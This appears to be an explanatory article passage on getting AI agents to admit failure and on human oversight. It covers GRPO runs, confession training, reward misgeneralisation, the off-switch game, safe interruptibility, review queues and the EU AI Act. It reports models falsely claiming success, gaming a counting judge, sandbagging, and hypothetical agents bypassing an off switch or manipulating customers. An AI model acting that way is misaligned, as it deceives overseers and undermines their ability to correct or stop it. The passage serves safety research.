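The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to admit failure by training it on 865 correct solutions and 135 failed searches that ended with an honest report. They then trained it for 300 steps with GRPO, rewarding only correct solutions. Each step used eight attempts at each of four problems.

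A failed attempt could end in one of three ways, shown here by examples that use the numbers above. In one, the agent acknowledged that it had found no exact solution. In another, it submitted 18 + 19 − 3 × 5, which is 22, without comment. In the third, it wrote "Yes!", appeared to verify its answer and submitted 18 − 5 − 3 + 5. That expression equals 15, uses the 5 twice and leaves out the 19.

### Twenty runs of the same training

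Feng and colleagues ran this training 20 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the problems and the random choices in the model's attempts. They then had each trained model attempt 20 difficult problems 24 times each. The models succeeded in 34.0 to 49.0 percent of their attempts, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7 to 90.3 percent. The standard deviation across runs was 3.9 times as large for the admission rate as for the success rate.

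The models had similar solve rates, but one admitted about 90 percent of its failures and another about 26 percent. Solve rate and admission rate were almost uncorrelated, so a developer who compared only solve rates could not tell which models admitted their failures. In 9 to 28 percent of failures, depending on the run, the model falsely claimed success.

The researchers chose the 20 test problems because the starting model failed them and admitted it. This choice doesn't explain the variation, because admission rates also ranged from 12 to 88 percent on 80 other problems.

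### Rounding errors and later sampling

Changes much smaller than a new seed had similar effects. Each training step adds up the contributions of 32 attempts, which a computer can process one at a time, all at once or in groups. The total is the same in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a different grouping can change the last digits. The researchers kept the seed and data fixed and tried six groupings. Repeating a run with the same grouping gave an identical result in all five checks.

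They also saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and resumed it ten times, changing only the random choices in later attempts. The table compares the three experiments. The last row gives the widest variation from eight such tests, and its solve rates come from a broader set of problems.

| What differed | Runs | Failures admitted (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 | 25.7–90.3 | 34.0–49.0 |
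| Grouping of attempts | 6 | 18.6–84.8 | 32.7–46.3 |
| Sampling after step 150 | 10 | 11.2–88.0 | 46–72 |

Small differences can grow because the model learns from its own attempts. A slightly different model writes slightly different attempts, which change the next update. The reward corrects changes that reduce the solve rate, but not a drift towards leaving failures unmentioned.

GRPO can also discourage admissions directly. When some attempts in a group succeed, it makes every word of the failed ones less likely, including any admission. Feng and colleagues found this effect in all 517 groups they examined. Protecting the admission from it raised disclosure by 19 points in three pairs of runs, but three larger experiments found no clear change. Removing the penalty on failed attempts lowered the solve rate by about 6 points and left the variation between runs in place, so the penalty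 doesn't explain why runs differ. Admissions didn't decline steadily either, as ten of the 20 models ended above the starting model's rate and ten below it.

### Other tasks and larger models

The variation also appeared in a second model family and in a task that required finding the shortest path through a grid.

| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
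| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7.2–90.3 | 37.5–49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–98.6 | 46–61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77.0 | 15.0–56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 5.6–62.8 | 30.2–61.9 |

The evidence from the two larger models is weaker because their solve rates also varied widely. It shows that the instability persists at these sizes, but not that it is specific to admissions. The habit might also have been fragile only because the researchers had just trained it into the models. The 32B model helps check this because they prompted it to admit failure instead of training it to. Its figures come from a program that searches for set phrases and misses many admissions. After correcting for this by reading samples, the researchers put the range at 17.3 to 100 percent.

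Admission rates do not always vary widely between runs. In eight runs with another training algorithm, PPO, models admitted between 67.3 and 81.4 percent of failures, and small tests of Gemma and Phi models did not show the same spread. With longer training, three runs of the 1.5B model had almost stopped using the usual admission phrases by step 600, while admission rates across five runs of the 7B model still ranged from 0 to 91.8 percent. All these experiments used small models on puzzles with exact answers, so they can't show how common the problem is in deployed agents.

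### Where an admission breaks down

To admit a failure, a model has to check its answer, begin a report and complete the admission. In a test with grid puzzles, the model rarely checked its grids or concluded that they were wrong until the researchers added examples of checking to its training.

In Countdown, the models usually reached a point where a report could begin, and differences between runs appeared after that point. The researchers cut failed attempts there and let the models continue. With nothing added, the models admitted 76 percent of failures on average. Adding the blank line that had preceded reports in training raised the average to 83 percent and made the runs more alike.

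Telling the models that their answer was wrong did not consistently raise admissions further. Supplying the first two words of the usual report raised them by another 14 points on average across a wider set of models. In this format, help starting the report mattered more than evidence of failure. The result doesn't show whether a model that didn't report a mistake had detected it. The blank line matters only because the training examples contained it. The 7B model, for example, wrote its reports without one.

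A control experiment shows that the instability isn't specific to admitting failure. The researchers put the phrase "Thanks for the question." in a random half of the training examples. After reinforcement learning, the models used it in anywhere from 0 to 90 percent of their answers. The researchers then added a visible marker to each prompt and trained the model to write the phrase after marker A but not after marker B. At the end of training, 19 of 20 runs followed this rule perfectly. Models seem to keep a habit more reliably when something in the prompt determines when to use it. Admitting failure has no such marker, because the model has to work out that it has failed.

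### Keeping failed answers close to the starting model

Feng and colleagues' remedy, *failure-conditional reference anchoring*, penalises the model for drifting from its starting policy on failed answers. It applies to every token of an answer that is wrong but correctly formatted:

penalty = β × (eᵈ − d − 1)

Here d is the token's log-probability under the starting model minus its log-probability under the current one, and β controls the strength of the penalty. The researchers set β to 0.04. If the two models give the token the same probability, d is 0 and there is no penalty. The part in brackets is 0.31 if the token is half as likely under the current model as under the starting one, and 6.7 if it is a tenth as likely. Correct answers carry no penalty, so the model can change freely on the problems it solves.

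| Setting | Pairs of runs | Variation in admissions, compared with no anchoring (%) | Change in solve rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 47 | −6.0 |
| 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 30 | −8.3 |
| 7B, Countdown | 19 | 32 | +6.9 |

Anchoring made admissions much more consistent in all three settings, but it lowered the small model's solve rate. Part of the gain in consistency came from slower learning, but the anchored 1.5B models still varied 36 percent less than unanchored ones at an earlier stage, when their solve rates were similar. The 7B model's higher solve rate comes from a single task, and Feng and colleagues don't conclude from it that larger models can be anchored without losing performance.

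On average, the 1.5B model admitted about as many Countdown failures as before, while the 7B model admitted 80 percent of its failures, up from 32 percent. The 7B model's false claims of success fell from 27 to 14 percent of failures, and its silent endings fell from 21 to 2 percent.

The loss in problem-solving performance may be hard to avoid. Anchoring only the admission at the end of an answer had no detectable effect. Anchoring only the failed reasoning that precedes the admission worked about as well as the full method but reduced performance about as much, probably because the model learns to solve problems by changing that same reasoning. Timing also matters. In models that had already trained with anchoring for 150 steps, continuing it halved the later variation, but the benefit was uncertain when the researchers first introduced it at step 150.

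### Rewarding admissions directly

A developer could instead pay the model for admitting failure, but a model can then earn the payment by giving up. Bottman and Oblomkov analyse this for a reward that pays b for "I don't know" and r for a correct answer. If the model answers correctly with probability p, trying pays pr on average, so training should favour trying when

pr ÷ b > 1

One model solved 70 percent of a set of school mathematics problems. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.8, trying earns only 0.7 on average, so the model would learn to give up on problems it can mostly solve. In seven experiments on logic, code and mathematics, no model stopped trying when trying earned more on average than giving up. Some also kept trying when it earned slightly less at first, because they improved quickly enough during training to make it worthwhile.

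Too large a reward for reporting problems can also cause false alarms. When the researchers set two code models' reward for finding bugs at three times the threshold, the models called about half of the correct programs faulty.

In Feng and colleagues' programming tests, directly rewarding honest reports could make them more common while the model still wrote some, but not after they had disappeared from its attempts, because the reward then had nothing to reinforce. A habit learned on one kind of failure also may not carry over to another. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried to reduce its o3 model's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 percent of the file reviews they left incomplete, though the task was possible but tedious.

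### Confession training

Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a *confession* (OpenAI, *How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). After the model answers, a system message asks it to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score never changes the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated gets additional reward for admitting it and loses none of the reward for its answer.

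In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect training to favor honest confessions even if the judge is fallible. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the task. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can instead show how it cheated. If the judge accepts that account more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying.

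One experiment supports this argument. The model had to write sentences of 12 and 18 words for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of all responses. The share of its misbehaviour that it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 40 percent of responses, for example, that share would be 11 percent.

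Barak and colleagues later compared the model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had broken an instruction and less likely to call itself unsure. When it had behaved well, training changed its confessions little. The improvement may therefore come as much from more careful checking as from greater honesty. To separate the two, researchers would need a test in which the untrained model knowingly lies in its confession.

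Results got worse on one test, which looked for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but the motive is the part of such a confession that matters most to an overseer.

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or to the model not realising it had made a mistake. The argument for honesty also weakens when a shortcut is hard to detect. If the judge would believe a denial 99 percent of the time but understand a complicated admission only 95 percent of the time, the denial earns more reward on average. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions about its problems honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

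### Preserving a habit or adding a report

Anchoring requires no judge and no definition of an honest report, which makes it useful for behaviors that are hard to score. But it can only preserve what the starting model already does. The 1.5B model admitted 68 percent of its Countdown failures both before reinforcement learning and after anchored training, so it still left nearly a third unreported. A developer who wants a higher rate has to train the model to admit more failures before anchored training begins.

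Confession training can improve on the starting model, and because it gives no extra reward for a failed answer, it doesn't encourage the model to give up. But the ordinary answer can still mislead. OpenAI found that models sometimes admitted in the confession what they had hidden in the answer, so a developer who read only the answer would miss it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) warns that training the same parameters for confessions and ordinary work could in theory harm task performance. It proposes using a small set of added parameters to produce the honest report and switching them off while the model works.

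The request for a confession is an explicit cue, like the marker in Feng and colleagues' control experiment, and might make reporting more consistent between training runs. But the cue determines only when the model writes a report, and the content still depends on how well the model judges its own work. A developer would have to train the model several times and measure the confessions from each run to find out how much they vary.

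Neither method helps with a failure the agent hasn't noticed. If the shop's agent still believes the expiry check was broken, it will report success in its closing message and list the bug as fixed in its confession.

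## What a human overseer can rest on an agent's self-correction

Even if the shop's agent noticed, repaired and honestly reported every mistake, the developer would still need to know what the agent counts as a mistake. Self-correction steers an agent back towards the goal it has, so if that goal is wrong, better self-correction makes the wrong result more likely.

### Correction towards the wrong goal

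A support agent rewarded for closing complaints could learn that a complaint closes soonest when the customer gives up, and so send long, unhelpful replies. Suppose 60 percent of customers give up at first and 40 percent write back. If the agent learns to treat each new message as a setback, and gets half of the customers who wrote back to give up too, the total rises to 80 percent. Its self-correction would have worked at every step, and an overseer reading the log would see an agent that detects problems and overcomes them.

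The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an agent can acquire a wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the developer rewards an imperfect stand-in for the real aim, as with the complaints. The report cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward itself can be correct, as it was for the CoinRun agent that learned to run right. In both cases the agent detects no error because it is succeeding by its own standard.

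### Rewards that no longer look familiar

A video game called Humans illustrates the problem and one possible answer to it. Small figures enter from the left, and the player has to get them off the right edge before they expire. One key makes the leading figure drill through an obstacle. Another makes it explode, which kills it and any figures nearby, and a large yellow frowning face appears. Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar at the top of the screen.

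A reward model learned to recognise rescues from recordings of a person playing well, and did so almost perfectly on new recordings. But it had mostly learned to respond to the growing yellow bar. The frowning face covers the bar in yellow, so the model gave explosions a higher reward than rescues. An agent trained on this model pressed the explode key constantly. If the agent had been better at correcting itself, it would have gone back for the survivors.

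In the proposed method, the agent compares the events that now earn it high reward with those in its training data. A classifier learned to tell images of explosions from images of rescues almost at once, but took longer to tell early levels from later ones, so the explosions and rescues differed more than the levels did. The agent then added the explosions to its training data as events worth no reward and trained a second reward model. The resulting policy drilled constantly, which is close to the best strategy. Using the lower of the two models' rewards in each situation also saved nearly everyone, but an equal mix of the two was unstable.

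The comparison shows only that something has changed. A new and better strategy would look as unfamiliar as a worse one, and an agent that treated everything unfamiliar as worthless could never improve on the person it learned from. A person has to look at the two sets of images and decide whether the change is an improvement.

A wrong goal can also pass the comparison if the events it rewards look normal. A follow-up test found that the repaired model still rewarded the bar's growth instead of the rescue. When the bar grew without a rescue, the model's response was 0.58 before the repair and 0.60 after it, and a rescue with a frozen bar still earned almost nothing. The repair stopped the explosions but left this goal in place because its new examples came from the agent's own play, where the bar always grows during a rescue, so they couldn't separate the two.

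Edited images of rescues with a frozen bar worked better, reducing the response to the bar alone from 0.52 to 0.19. But whoever made those images already knew that the rescue mattered and the bar didn't. An overseer who finds a mismatch has good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that the goal is right.

### The off-switch game

A wrong goal does less damage if people can stop the agent. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason to let them. The robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it is unsure of U, which may be negative. It can propose the action and wait for the human's decision, bypass the human and act at once, or switch itself off. The table shows what the human receives in each case.

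| Robot's choice | Human presses the switch | Human lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The agent is designed to do whatever is best for the human. Suppose a shop's agent could refund every customer whose code expired early. It estimates a 70 percent chance that the refunds are worth 10 to the shop and a 30 percent chance that they cost it 20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the developer always decides correctly, waiting for the developer's decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because the developer stops the refunds only when they would do harm.

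Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the human's decision has to depend on the action's value. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to wait.

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the developer decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is still better than acting at once as long as e is below 46 percent. An overconfident agent tolerates far fewer mistakes. If it is 99 percent sure that the refunds are worth 10, it values acting at 9.7 and waiting at 9.9 − 10.1e, so it waits only if it expects the developer to be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. If the true chance is still 70 percent and the developer is wrong 10 percent of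 the time, this agent bypasses the developer and earns the shop 1 on average, when waiting would have earned 5.7.

An agent that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting for a human who never makes mistakes, and it does worse if it waits for one who does. Sometimes the agent would be right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

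For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive

advantage of waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how much the human's chance of approving rises, on average, for each unit of extra value. A developer who approves everything has zero responsiveness and never overrules the agent, so both terms are zero and waiting makes no difference.

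In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the problem so that the robot has to estimate the human's preferences from what the human communicates. In this version, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

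The original off-switch game covers a single decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human and is uncertain how to do so. An agent trained on a fixed reward has no such uncertainty, so the theorem can guide the design of agents but provides little evidence about how existing ones will behave.

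### Interruptions that teach the wrong lesson

Even an agent that accepts being stopped may learn something unwanted from the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the trips outside, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors even though the owner still wants the outside boxes brought in.

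A robot could learn to disable the button that interrupts it, or to seek interruptions if they increased its reward. *Safe interruptibility* means that the agent learns neither behavior. However often people interrupt it, it eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions, so that it isn't part of the task. Whether the agent then learns from it depends on how the algorithm updates its Q-values. After the robot goes outside, two standard algorithms use different targets:

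Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

If we ignore discounting and later trips, the robot's best action outside is always to carry a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning therefore values going outside at 1 even if a person stops the robot on half its trips. Sarsa averages in the shutdowns and values going outside at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, although Sarsa becomes so if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends safe interruptibility to several agents learning together.

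The proof requires the button to fail occasionally at first, because if it always worked, the agent might never explore some situations well enough to learn the best policy. Under one schedule that meets this condition, the button works with probability 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a situation, which is 90 percent on the 100th visit and 99 percent on the 10,000th. The button is therefore least reliable on early visits, which is a problem for an operator who needs it to work the first time, such as one trying to keep a robot from falling off a cliff.

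*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports that policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, are not safely interruptible without modification, though a simple change sometimes makes them so. A language-model coding agent with fixed parameters learns nothing when a developer stops it, but its maker may use the logs to train the next version. If stopped sessions count as failures, training discourages everything in them, including the honest question that prompted the developer to step in. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving those sessions out probably introduces a bias of its own. For example, if developers mostly stop the agent after it explains a bad plan, the remaining sessions will contain fewer explanations.

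Some researchers deliberately penalise an agent for being interrupted, as Xue and colleagues did with their driving agent. This works if people intervene when the agent makes real mistakes. But if they miss some kinds of mistake, the agent can avoid the penalty just as well by making those. Safe interruptibility removes this incentive but does not correct a wrong goal. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct, and an agent with a wrong reward would resume pursuing it after each interruption.

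### A review queue of 1,000 tasks

To stop an agent, someone has to notice that its work is wrong. Reviewers can save time by automatically accepting work when the agent is confident and checking only the rest, but Kaddour and colleagues, who measured the overconfidence of three coding models, note that this becomes dangerous when confidence is a poor guide to success.

In a hypothetical queue based on their figures, an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds at 28 percent, the average of the three models' success rates, so 720 tasks fail. The queue accepts everything with a stated confidence of 0.7 or more. With an ordinary review prompt, 72 percent of failures were rated that high, compared with 45 percent when the prompt asked for a search for bugs.

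| | Ordinary review | Told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures accepted unseen | 518 | 324 |
| Failures sent to a person | 202 | 396 |
| Smallest possible share of failures among accepted work | 65% | 54% |

The last row assumes that all 280 successes scored 0.7 or more, and even then most of the accepted work is broken. Kaddour and colleagues don't report how many successes scored that high. If some scored lower, an even larger share of the accepted work would be broken.

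Raising the threshold wouldn't necessarily help. When Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was near 100 percent, only about 20 percent of its patches worked. Requiring several models to agree is no safer. Before any work began, the three models predicted the same outcome for 87 percent of tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence beyond coding. GPT-5.1 agents overestimated their success on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. Across the study's five models, average success fell slightly, from 28.6 to 27.0 percent, as the agents did more to track their own uncertainty.

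Independent tests would remove many of the accepted failures. If they caught 80 percent, 104 of the 518 would remain, or 65 of the 324. But they have to be independent in what they check. If the shop's agent misreads a bug report and then writes the tests itself, the tests will probably contain the same misreading. If such tests caught only 30 percent of the failures, 363 of the 518 would remain.

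Random audits remove few failures but show how common they are. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen accepted patches would find about 32 faulty ones in the best case under ordinary review, and would know at once that the rule was not working. Confirming that a rule works well takes more patches. If 2 percent of accepted patches were faulty, an audit of 50 would find none 36 percent of the time. The developer would need about 150 clean patches in a row to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 2 percent.

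Audits also cover failures that tests can't detect, such as a patch that correctly implements a misreading of a report. They should sample real work. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from actual use, so good test results may not carry over to real work.

### What official bodies ask for

In the European Union, the legal standard for human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers systems the law classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

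- understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system, with a button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

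These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Such systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. An agent that repairs discount codes would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screened the shop's job applicants would fall under employment.

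Article 14 doesn't let an agent's own checks replace a person who can understand and stop it. An agent's warnings could help that person spot anomalies, but its confidence could increase automation bias, a risk that the article addresses. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that the duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. Training on automation bias might satisfy an inspector without changing how people review patches when they have hundreds to check each week.

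*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is closer to how people use agents in practice, since it accepts that nobody can approve every step of a long task. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Developers should build ways for agents to pause and ask for input, and relax approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates that it is reliable. They should judge reliability by audit results rather than by the agent's stated confidence or record of corrections, because audits show how much of its finished work was right and the other two don't. A new model version should probably have to demonstrate its reliability again, because training runs that differ only in random choices can produce agents that differ greatly in how readily they admit failure.

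The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, but its evidence supports caution. Bengio and colleagues conclude that failures by agents can do more harm because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that no combination of methods yet provides enough reliability for critical fields. In February 2026, they wrote that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Agents have improved quickly since then, but the newest coding and research agents still make claims about their work that their own records contradict.

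### Useful filter or false assurance

The best argument for using self-monitoring is that agents' negative assessments of their own work tend to be accurate. The web-research agents that Li and colleagues tested had nearly always failed when they finished with low confidence, and agents' reports of a shortfall in *AgentSWE* were reliable too. A developer who reads these cases first will find real faults quickly, with almost no effort.

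Low-confidence warnings missed more than half of the web agents' failures, and roughly half of the attempts without a warning had failed. Models also tend to judge their own work leniently. An overseer can therefore reasonably add a review when an agent reports doubt, but it is risky to skip one because the agent is confident. Reviewing confident work takes more time than accepting it automatically. Where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, a developer might still accept confident work and audit a sample.

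An agent's warnings can also change how carefully people read everything else. Suppose 20 of 100 patches are faulty, and a reviewer who reads them all with equal care catches 70 percent of the faults and misses 6. The agent then starts flagging half of the faulty patches. The reviewer catches 9 of these 10 and misses 1. But if the reviewer now skims the unflagged patches, catching only 3 of their 10 faults and missing 7, the total number of missed faults rises from 6 to 8, even though every flag was correct. In this example, the flags help only if the reviewer still catches more than half of the faults in unflagged patches.

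*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight of capable systems is likely to decline. Overseeing such a system is tedious and gives people little practice at the work the system does, so they are least prepared for the rare cases that need them most. The paper calls this the irony of automation. A better agent could make the problem worse, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong for weeks has less reason to look closely.

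*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs for approval to be more than a formality: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. An agent's self-monitoring can supply some of the evidence and save the reviewer some time. The authority and the way to change the outcome have to come from the organisation and from limits on what the agent may do without permission.

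An organisation can measure whether reviewers are still paying attention. The developer's manager could slip patches with known faults into the unflagged work, keep them out of the live shop, and count how many the developer catches. If the developer caught fewer than half, the shop would do better to hide the agent's flags until the developer has read each patch once.
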